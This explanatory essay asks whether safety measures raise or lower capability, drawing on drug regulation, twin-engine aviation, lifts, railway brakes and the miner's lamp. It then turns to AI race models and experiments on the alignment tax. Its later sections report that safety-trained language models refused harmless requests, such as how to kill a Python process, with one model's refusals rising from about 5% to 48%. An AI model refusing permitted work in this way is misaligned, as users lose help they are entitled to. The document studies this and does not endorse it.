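Before 1962 an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 180 days, the company could sell it. Then doctors in Europe found that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects. Congress responded by requiring companies to also prove that new drugs worked, removing the time limit and giving the agency control over clinical trials.

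Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds sold as drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70, after the 1962 US Drug Amendments. He fitted a model to the years 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model projected about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. The law saved them at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs by his estimate, and he thought that figure should be more than halved. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

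Peltzman's model used only 15 years of data to estimate four numbers, and the count of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more cautious with or without the new law. The decline was much sharper in America than elsewhere, so the FDA's argument that chemists were running out of easy discoveries can't fully explain it. Peltzman reports that America introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. The law clearly reduced the number of new drugs, though perhaps by fewer than 25 a year.

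Peltzman's claim that the missing drugs were as good as the rest is weaker. He classified new compounds using evaluations by the American Medical Association, and 20% of those from 1960–62 were doubtful or poor value, compared with about 10% of those from 1964–70. He discounted this difference because it fell just short of statistical significance. He also left out combinations of existing drugs and copies under new brand names, which fell from about 298 a year to 94. When the National Academy of Sciences and the FDA reviewed drugs approved before 1962, including many combinations, they found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman's study also left the law's effect on safety to a separate work.

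The enabling claim can also be made for medicines. The economist Marc Law explains that buyers can't easily tell whether a drug works, so a trusted approval could make them willing to buy more. Peltzman acknowledged in a footnote that if people had doubted new drugs before the 1962 law, it might have raised demand enough to outweigh the cost of complying, and companies would have introduced more drugs.

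If approval had made doctors more confident, each new drug should have sold better. Peltzman found that the average new drug took about 0.1% of prescriptions both before and after the law. That result depends on leaving out diuretics and oral contraceptives, two groups of drugs invented just before 1960. With them included, sales per new drug rose by about half. Peltzman thought these drugs were a legacy of earlier research, and the increase had disappeared by 1967–70.

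The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has since argued that the FDA's reputation supports the whole market, because doctors trust its approval when they prescribe unfamiliar drugs. This is plausible but hard to test when every legal drug has approval. Covid vaccines came closest to a test, because Americans could get them under an emergency authorisation before full approval. In June 2021, 31% of unvaccinated adults told the health research group KFF that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. When full approval came in August, vaccinations rose much less than the survey had suggested.

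The vaccines also suggest that regulators can reduce delay without giving up trials. Companies tested them on tens of thousands of people but overlapped the trial stages and began manufacturing before they had the results. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the faster approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. By 1976, developing a drug in the ordinary way cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation.

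### Aircraft with two engines

From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a pilot who had lost one needed to be able to land before the other failed too. Twin-engine aircraft could fly much farther than the rule allowed, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown had crossed the Atlantic in a twin-engine bomber in 1919. But under the rule, airlines needed aircraft with three or four engines to carry passengers on direct ocean routes.

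Jet engines proved much more reliable, and regulators gradually extended the limit under the ETOPS ("extended operations") rules. A longer limit lets an aircraft cross a wider gap between airports. The gap can be twice the distance the aircraft can fly within the limit, because at the midpoint it can turn either way. If it flies at 400 knots on one engine in still air, a 60-minute limit allows a gap of 800 nautical miles.

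| Limit in minutes | American approval | Widest gap at 400 knots, nautical miles | Routes it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1953 | 800 | Routes over land and near coasts |
| 120 | 1985 | 1,600 | Most direct North Atlantic routes |
| 180 | 1988 | 2,400 | California to Hawaii and most other ocean routes |
| 207 | 2000 | 2,760 | More direct North Pacific routes when airports were closed |
| 330 | 2011 | 4,400 | Far southern routes, such as Auckland to Buenos Aires |

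European regulators went further in 2014 and approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

Airlines had to show that their engines were reliable before they could use the longer limits. The 120-minute limit required a record of no more than about one engine shutdown in 20,000 hours of running, and the 180-minute limit about one in 50,000. On a ten-hour flight at the first rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the other stops during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000, so the chance of both is 1 in 10 million. At the second rate, with a three-hour diversion, the chance of both is about 1 in 42 million, roughly a quarter of the risk under the shorter limit.

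This assumes that the engines fail independently, but one mistake can stop both. In 2001 a fuel leak left an Air Transat A330 without power over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided it to the Azores. ETOPS rules therefore also cover maintenance. For example, airlines avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit.

The longer limits had a large effect on air travel. In the 1990s the twin-engine Boeing 767 became the most common airliner on the North Atlantic, and airlines could fly directly between cities with too few passengers to fill a jumbo jet. Fuel costs and deregulation also encouraged this, and airlines would have wanted reliable engines anyway, because failures are expensive. But without the longer limits, they couldn't have used twin-engine aircraft on the most direct routes.

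### Lifts

In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York and had the rope cut. The platform's weight had kept a spring bent. Without the rope's pull, the spring straightened and pushed catches into toothed rails on either side, which stopped the platform almost at once. Three years later his company installed a passenger lift in a five-storey shop.

Tall buildings took decades to arrive after this brake, so it did not make skyscrapers possible on its own. They needed lifts of some kind, because few people would rent rooms more than five or six floors up without one. They also needed a way to carry their weight without very thick walls. Chicago's Monadnock Building, which opened in 1891, has 16 storeys on brick walls about six feet thick at the base, and going much higher would have left little usable space on the ground floor. A steel frame carries the weight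 instead, so the walls can be thin. Early lifts also wound their rope on to a drum, which had to be bigger for a taller building. From about 1903, electric lifts with a counterweight gripped the rope with a grooved wheel, which removed that limit. By 1913 the Woolworth Building had reached nearly 800 feet.

It is hard to divide the credit between the brake, the frame and the motor, just as it is with Fishlow's brakes, rails and locomotives. Without the lift or the frame, buildings would have stopped getting taller, but it is less clear what would have happened without the brake. English mills were carrying workers in hoists by the 1830s, before Otis. Later lifts hung from several ropes, each strong enough to hold the car. Without the brake, builders might have gone just as high with more deaths, or the public might have refused to ride. The brake probably mattered most in the early years,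 when lifts hung from one or two ropes and passengers had little reason to trust them, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

### Four features of the cases

| Case | Did it relax a physical limit? | Did the rule set a result or a method? | Could people test it cheaply? | Did costs keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1865 | No | Method: speed, crew and walker | Obedience yes, safety no | No |
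| Nuclear plants | No | Both, with detailed methods for construction | No | Yes |
| Medicines | No | Result, proved by an approved method | No | Yes |
| Twin-engine aircraft | No, a legal one | Mostly a result, with some methods | Fairly cheaply, from ordinary flights | No |
| Lift brake | Possibly, along with frames and motors | No rule at first | Yes | No |

The first feature explains less than the railway comparison would suggest. Strong brakes made it physically possible for a train to stop from a higher speed, whereas reliable aircraft engines changed what regulators would allow. Airlines still gained a great deal. Safety work can help an operator do something that was previously impossible, illegal or too frightening for customers.

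Rules that set a result usually leave engineers more room than rules that prescribe a method. The 1865 Act prescribed how drivers had to be safe, so a better car did not help them. The 1947 American signalling order left more room because it offered a choice of devices and applied only above certain speeds. The drug law also set a result, but complying with it was still very expensive because proving that a drug works can take years.

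Easy, inexpensive testing is the explanation that fits these cases best, as long as the test measures safety rather than obedience. A policeman could easily see whether the required person was walking in front of a car, but he could not judge its brakes that way. Otis could show in a few seconds that his brake worked. Airlines collected evidence on their engines while earning money from the flights. Nobody can test a nuclear plant by letting it melt down, so inspectors rely on documents and on watching the work, and it is hard to say when they have enough evidence.

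That may also be why costs kept growing in nuclear power and medicines. After an accident, a regulator can always ask for another analysis or a larger trial, and the company cannot quickly show that the extra work would add nothing. Costs also grew because productivity at nuclear construction sites fell and drug companies moved on to diseases that were harder to treat. With five cases and four features, many other explanations would fit equally well, so the pattern is only a reason to look at testing costs first in a new case.

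### The bias from choosing famous cases

All five cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember the red flag because it sounds absurd and Otis's brake because he demonstrated it dramatically. Thousands of ordinary measures, such as machine guards and fire doors, probably cost a little and hardly changed output. Suppose that out of 100 measures, 90 change output by no more than 1%, five raise it by 20% and five lower it by 20%. If writers choose only from the ten with large effects, readers will conclude that safety usually has a large effect and argue about whether it raises or lowers output.

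The best-known cases are also biased in two opposite directions. A safety device that made a product useless tends to disappear with the product, so the devices still in use are disproportionately the ones that worked well. This favours the claim that safety investment raises what a technology can do. But people notice a cancelled power station more easily than an accident that never happened, which favours the claim that safety investment lowers it. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

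Famous cases also get exaggerated. People have described a delay of a few years to British cars as a quarter of a century, and have credited the lift brake with making skyscrapers possible. Checking a few dates shows that both effects were considerably smaller.

A fairer method would be to study every rule that an agency made over some period. Economists at Resources for the Future, an American research institute, came closer to this in 2000, when they compared forecasts with results for about two dozen rules, mostly on pollution and workplace hazards. Regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than underestimated it. However, the economists could include only rules that somebody had already gone back to study. A rule can also cost less than its forecast and still reduce what an industry can do.

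## Whether safer equipment led to more risk-taking

A railroad that fits better brakes can keep its old timetable and have fewer accidents, or it can run heavier or faster trains and give up some of the extra safety. Economists call the second response risk compensation. It is a problem for anyone who wants safety equipment to raise capability, because the more an operator does with a safer machine, the less the equipment reduces harm. If operators take on enough extra risk, total harm rises.

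### American railway deaths after 1893

Congress aimed the Safety Appliance Act at the dangers of coupling cars and working hand brakes from their roofs. The table shows annual deaths per 1,000 workers, using figures from *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. The row for other causes is the total minus coupling and braking deaths, and it includes deaths from collisions, derailments and men being struck by trains.

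| Group and cause | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| All American railway workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Coupling and braking deaths fell by 2.17 per 1,000 over the period, but deaths from other causes rose by 1.00, which cancelled nearly half of the gain. We would expect this if railroads used the new equipment to run more and heavier trains. But they were also hiring many inexperienced men as traffic recovered from the depression of the 1890s, which may also have raised deaths. The first column is slightly unreliable because it may mix two years. Its coupling rate matches the figures McDonald gives for 1893.

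McDonald's yearly figures are good evidence that the couplers worked. Coupling injuries fell from 49 per 1,000 trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1908. Much of the drop came between 1899 and 1901, when the rate fell from 28 to 11 as the extended deadline for the equipment passed. The death rate is harder to interpret. It fell from 1.73 per 1,000 to 1.13 in the first year, when few railroads could have changed their couplers but the depression had cut traffic. It reached 0.63 in 1902 but was back up to 1.06 in 1904. Men may have grown less careful around the new couplers, but a trade journal of the time thought that better reporting was hiding some of the improvement.

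Deaths fell more relative to traffic. Interpolating between Fishlow's ten-yearly totals suggests that freight traffic grew about 2.4-fold between 1893 and 1908, so coupling deaths per ton-mile fell by roughly 73%. The death rate for all railway workers fell by only 6% between 1889 and 1901, but traffic per worker rose by about 23%, so deaths per unit of traffic fell by about a quarter.

Collisions did not improve in the same way. In the decade before the Act, deaths in train accidents ranged from 0.55 per million train-miles in 1885 to 1.02 in 1887, with no downward trend. After the Act, the Interstate Commerce Commission counted about 5,000 collisions in 1902 and 8,000 in 1907. Freight traffic grew by about half in those five years, so collisions rose at least as fast, even though most freight trains now had air brakes. Nearly 12,000 people died on American railroads in 1907 (Aldrich 2010,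 *Death Rode the Rails*). More than half were neither passengers nor employees, and many were walking on the tracks.

Calculated from the Commission's figures, the passenger death rate was about 24 per billion passenger-miles in 1890, 15 in 1900, 22 in the very bad year of 1907 and 10 in 1910. A few wrecks can change the rate for a whole year, and passenger trains had air brakes long before 1893. These figures are therefore weak evidence of the Act's effect, though they do show that it didn't end collisions.

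Fishlow noticed that accident losses took a larger share of operating expenses in 1910 than in 1880 or 1890. He thought the share might have been higher without the safety appliances, or might have been lower because trains would have run more slowly. The comparison is weak evidence of risk compensation because accidents had become more expensive for railroads. A federal law of 1908 made it much easier for injured railway workers to sue, and a death that had once cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000, so losses could rise even if injuries fell.

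### The miner's safety lamp

Coal miners once worked by candles, which could ignite the methane that seeped out of the coal. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy designed a lamp with its flame enclosed in fine wire gauze. Methane could pass through the gauze and burn inside, but the metal carried away so much heat that the flame couldn't spread to the gas outside. Miners began using the lamp in 1816.

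John Buddle, who managed collieries in north-east England, told a House of Lords committee that he thought the safety lamp had greatly reduced the accidents it was meant to prevent (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, 1829). Yet the loss of life had stayed about the same over 34 years, and miners had had the lamp for a little under half of that time. He attributed this to owners now working mines they "could not have possibly worked without it". Before the lamp, the only alternative to a naked flame in such mines was a steel mill, a hand-turned wheel that struck sparks from a flint. It gave little light, needed two people to take turns at it and could cause an explosion. The lamp cost five or six shillings, and owners used it to reopen old collieries with some of the best coal.

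The Davy lamp is a clear case of safety equipment adding capability, and the added capability was dangerous. In 1835 a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20%. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a history of the subject, says the committee attributed the increase to higher output, larger workings and the opening of more gassy seams. While the committee was sitting, an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys in a seam that Buddle said could be worked only with the Davy lamp.

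The totals are unreliable, though, because many counties sent no returns, and some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping. Output also grew. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east coalfield rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply, and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. The two sets of figures are compatible. If deaths rose by 20% and output by 50%, for example, deaths per ton would fall by 20%.

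Some of the later deaths were not caused by greater risk-taking. Edwards writes in *The Miners' Safety Lamp* that the gauze rusted in wet mines and that the lamp was unsafe in strong air currents. The 1835 committee had every known lamp tested in a London laboratory, and gas exploded inside all but one of them. Miners had to buy their own lamps, and many disliked the dim light. Edwards also says that owners put off installing equipment to remove gas. That would be risk compensation if they delayed because they trusted the lamp, but not if they would have delayed anyway to save money. Buddle, whose business depended on the gassy seams, mentions none of this in his account.

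### Peltzman and the car driver

From the mid-1960s, American rules required new cars to have seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, padded dashboards and other protection. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without this equipment. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, the economist who had studied the 1962 drug law, fitted a model to data from before the rules and used it to project deaths in later years. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a sentence that still opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He argued that drivers who felt safer drove faster or less carefully, so that fewer of them died in each crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died.

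Two other economists, Lave and Weber, had suggested the idea in 1970, but Peltzman was the first to claim he had found a complete offset. Other researchers soon attacked his result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several studies of actual crashes had found large reductions in occupant deaths, whereas Peltzman had relied on national trends. In a model like Peltzman's, everything unusual about the late 1960s counts as an effect of the rules.

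*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) repeated the exercise and found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

Seat belt laws later provided a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. Belts protect only the people wearing them, so if belted drivers take more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant evidence of this. It also found that belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency claimed, but this may be because people who start wearing a belt because of a law differ from those who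 already wore one. A 2023 reassessment with 22 more years of data, recorded in FORRT's database of replications, found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

The evidence for compensation is stronger for brakes. Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. In the 1980s researchers in Munich followed a fleet of taxis and found that those with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. Observers rode as passengers without knowing which taxis had antilock brakes, and they recorded riskier driving in the taxis that had them. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers in Washington State and similarly found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant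 effect on collisions or injuries. It suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

Drivers notice better brakes every time they use them, but notice a collapsible steering column only in a crash. That may be why brakes seem to change behaviour more than most of the equipment Peltzman studied. If so, we should expect risk compensation with railway brakes too, since managers and drivers knew exactly what brakes their trains had.

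### One operator choosing a speed

A simple model can show when extra risk-taking cancels a safety gain. Suppose an operator would run at *V* = 60 mph if there were no danger, because beyond that speed the extra fuel and wear cost more than the time saved is worth. The value of going 1 mph faster falls linearly with speed, from *a* at 0 mph to zero at *V*. The expected harm on each trip is *kv*², where *v* is the speed and *k* measures how dangerous the equipment is. For now, suppose the operator pays for all of the harm.

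The operator speeds up until the value of another 1 mph equals the extra harm, so

a(1 − v/V) = 2kv

which gives v = V/(1 + D), where D = 2kV/a. Better equipment halves k and therefore halves D. The table shows what happens from four starting points, with harm on a scale where 100 is the highest level this operator would ever choose.

| D before and after | Speed before and after, mph | Harm before and after | Change in harm |
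|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 12 to 20 | 64 to 89 | +39% |
| 2 to 1 | 20 to 30 | 89 to 100 | +13% |
| 1 to 0.5 | 30 to 40 | 100 to 89 | −11% |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 40 to 48 | 89 to 64 | −28% |

If the operator had kept its old speed, harm would have fallen by 50% in every row. Instead, harm rises if the operator had been going below about 41% of its ideal speed (25 mph here) because of the danger, and falls if it was already going faster. The exact turning point depends on the shapes I assumed for the value of speed and for harm, but regardless of those shapes, the operators who were holding back the most have the most to gain from speeding up. Buddle's gassy seams, which nobody could work before the lamp, are an extreme example of the first row. Most of the car studies look more like the last row.

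This is awkward for the enabling claim, which also depends on operators holding back when they lack the equipment. In the first row, speed rises by two thirds, the largest gain in capability, and harm also increases the most. When something else fixes the speed, such as a weak engine or a legal limit, speed does not rise and harm falls by the full 50%.

A safety improvement can be worthwhile even if it leads to more harm. If an operator that pays for all the harm speeds up after the improvement, the faster trips must be worth more to it than the extra accidents cost, because it could have kept its old speed.

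The answer changes if other people bear the harm. An operator that pays nothing for accidents runs at 60 mph whatever its brakes are like. It causes harm of 400 with the same equipment that led the careful operator to choose 30 mph and cause harm of 100. Better brakes halve the careless operator's harm to 200, because it doesn't speed up in response. This may partly explain why the automatic coupler reduced injuries so much, since railroads had paid for few of them. In this model, better equipment can leave society worse off overall only if the operator pays for less than half of the harm but was still cautious enough before the improvement to speed up a lot after it.

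### Competing AI developers

The operator in that model has no rivals, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

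Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount δ, it loses δ/n, because its safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and each such win is worth es more than losing. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(ne)

or at full safety if that is more than 1. With μ = 1, two completely hostile teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five such teams run an 80% risk. If the five are only half as hostile, the risk is 60%.

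More information can make the race more dangerous. If each of two hostile teams knows its own skill, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its safety to catch up. The risk is also 67% if everyone's skill is public, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. But making skills public can also lower the risk. With two half-hostile teams, the same model gives a risk of about 56% when each team knows only its own skill and 42% when all skills are public.

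Armstrong and his co-authors didn't examine the effect of a safety discovery, but we can adapt their formula for teams that don't know their own skill. The effect depends on the kind of discovery. Suppose researchers reduce the alignment tax, so that teams give up half as much performance for each unit of safety. The teams then choose twice as much safety, and the risk for five hostile teams falls from 80% to 60%.

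Suppose the discovery instead halves the chance of disaster at any level of precaution, as an emergency brake might. Precautions then reduce the risk by less, but skipping them helps a team in the race just as much. Two hostile teams drop all their precautions, and the risk stays at 50%. For two teams with e at 0.8, the risk rises from 37.5% to 50%. Five hostile teams took so few precautions before the discovery that their risk still falls, from 80% to 50%.

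In *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues studied how safety discoveries affect developers who want both safety and performance. These developers can respond to a discovery by pursuing more performance, which can leave everyone at greater risk. As an illustration, suppose that risk grows with the square of a system's capability and that a discovery halves the risk at any given capability. Developers who respond by making their systems more than 41% more capable end up with more risk than before. Whether a discovery increases risk overall depends on how strongly capability raises risk and how much developers gain from being ahead.

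*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a later paper by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager, used a similar model to study the price of computing power. In the model, developers split their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it.

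Whether regulation helps also depends on the length of the race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers who copy successful strategies. In short races, developers who ignore safety do better, and regulation may be needed. In longer races, safety rules sometimes make society worse off because the benefits of faster progress outweigh the risk.

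These papers derive their results from assumptions, and nobody has good measurements of the most important quantities, such as enmity or how much performance is lost for each unit of safety. Some of the assumptions are doubtful. In Armstrong's model, one team takes the whole prize, and a developer can't lose customers by releasing an unsafe product. A developer that expects to sell many versions of its system over many years has more reason to be careful than a team that expects a single race.

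## Experiments that measure the alignment tax in language models

Researchers can measure the alignment tax more directly than anyone could measure the effect of air brakes, because they can copy a model, train one copy and leave the other alone. They then give both copies the same tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

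where the score comes from general tests such as mathematics, coding and science questions. Researchers score safety separately, usually by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. If a model scores 60 before alignment and 57 after, the tax is 3 points. If it scores 62 after, the tax is −2.

Scores have sometimes gone up after safety training, but some definitions of the alignment tax rule this out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training. Other definitions count any improvement as a tax of zero. The experiments don't justify either choice.

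### The first measurements

In 2021 researchers at Anthropic ran the comparison with a prompt instead of training. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before each test question. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models clearly worse and the two largest noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, although changing the format of the questions affected scores far more. The researchers warned that methods stronger than a prompt might reduce performance more.

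OpenAI tested actual alignment training the next year in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and used their work to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had examples of the task in its prompt. When it was supposed to work from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The alignment training used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

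However, the training caused the losses that Leike described. Scores fell on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible endings for short descriptions (HellaSwag), and on translating French into English. Mixing in pretraining data raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but left the other scores below GPT-3's. It still worked better than increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which lowered the answers' reward model scores and never fully restored the reading scores.

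Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 therefore depends on the task. It did better on most of what OpenAI's customers asked for, but worse on some of the tasks researchers usually tested. Question answering and classification, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences as those who had, which suggests that InstructGPT's gains did not just reflect the tastes of the people who trained it.

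Most of that gain came from teaching the model to do what users ask, which a company would want even if it cared nothing about safety. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT gave much more toxic answers than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT's success is good evidence that one part of alignment training adds capability, but it doesn't show how much capability a model loses by refusing harmful requests.

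In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared many ways of reducing the alignment tax and found that averaging the model's parameters from before and after alignment was especially effective. If a parameter's value is w₀ before alignment and w₁ after, the developer uses (1 − *a*)w₀ + *a*w₁, choosing *a* to get the best compromise between alignment and the model's earlier abilities. They then improved on this by letting *a* vary between layers, and tested the improved method on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Averaging reduces the tax but usually doesn't eliminate it.

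### Safety training for reasoning models

Since 2024 developers have trained many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects these reasoning models. They trained copies of s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain much longer reasoning written by another model.

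The researchers tested each copy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and asked it 1,000 harmful questions.

| Stage | Average reasoning score, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3 | 30.8 |

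Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points. Training on DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost performance. Capability training also reduced safety, since teaching the model to reason more than tripled its harmful answers (first two rows of the table).

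Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. But their results for two other 32-billion-parameter models suggest that the loss of capability isn't proportional to the gain in safety. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's model by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO's score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

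### Rewriting the training examples

Learning to refuse dangerous requests can make a model worse at mathematics, and the reason isn't obvious. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that because people or other models had written the training examples, training on them also pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. The researchers asked the model to put each example's reasoning and refusal into its own words, then trained it on these rewrites. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they used the original instead.

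| Model | Training on DirectRefusal | Reasoning, % | Safe answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Original examples | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B | Rewritten examples | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B | Original examples | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| s1.1-32B | Rewritten examples | 60.1 | 93.9 |

The original examples badly damaged the smaller model, which scored 25.8% on GPQA, about what it would get by guessing among the four choices for each question. Rewriting the examples removed about three quarters of the smaller model's loss and three fifths of the larger model's, but lowered safety by about three percentage points. Rewriting helped less with another collection, STAR-1, where it reduced the loss from 17 points to 14. The mismatch in writing therefore explains much of the tax in some experiments but not all of it.

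The researchers also tried a lighter form of training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With rewritten examples, the smaller model then gave 98.7% safe answers and scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly higher than before any safety training, which would be a small negative tax. But with the original examples, the lightly trained model scored exactly the same on all three main safety tests as it had before safety training. That training seems to have had almost no effect, so something other than the rewriting may explain the difference.

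Training on just ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which collection the examples came from. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests and that training mostly got it to refuse them. But training also made the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). On a test of such questions, the model answered all of them before training and only half after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. Users would notice this loss, but the reasoning scores don't measure it.

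### Training for safety and reasoning together

Sun, Liu and colleagues reported in *SAVeR²* (November 2026) that they had effectively eliminated the alignment tax. They used reinforcement learning on harmful requests and on mathematics, coding and general problems at the same time. For harmful requests, another AI model scored whether the reasoning assessed the danger, whether any of the text was harmful, whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and whether it offered a useful alternative.

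At each step of training, one direction of change would most improve safety and another would most improve reasoning. Call them s and r. If they conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r/|r|²)r

which removes the part of s that works against r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), then s·r is −3 and s′ is (0, 4). The safety step shrinks from 5 units to 4 and no longer pushes against reasoning. This protects reasoning exactly only for very small steps, because a larger step can change which direction is best.

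| Parameters | Capability before and after, % | Safety before and after, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 to 47.4 | 31.0 to 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 to 64.8 | 44.0 to 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 to 73.8 | 60.8 to 94.3 |

(The paper gives 65.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model's starting safety, but its eight safety scores average 60.8.)

These capability changes are tiny. The largest model's average would have fallen slightly if it had solved one fewer of the 30 AIME problems. The extra training in mathematics and coding might also have raised the scores and hidden a loss from the safety training. Ruling this out would require comparing each model with one that had the same mathematics and coding training but no safety training, and the main results compare it only with the starting model.

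Sun and colleagues' method may have preserved the 7-billion-parameter model's ability to solve problems, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The starting model refused 4.7% of them on average across three tests. After training, it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the researchers added harmless requests to the training. The safety scores in the table match the version that refused 47.7%.

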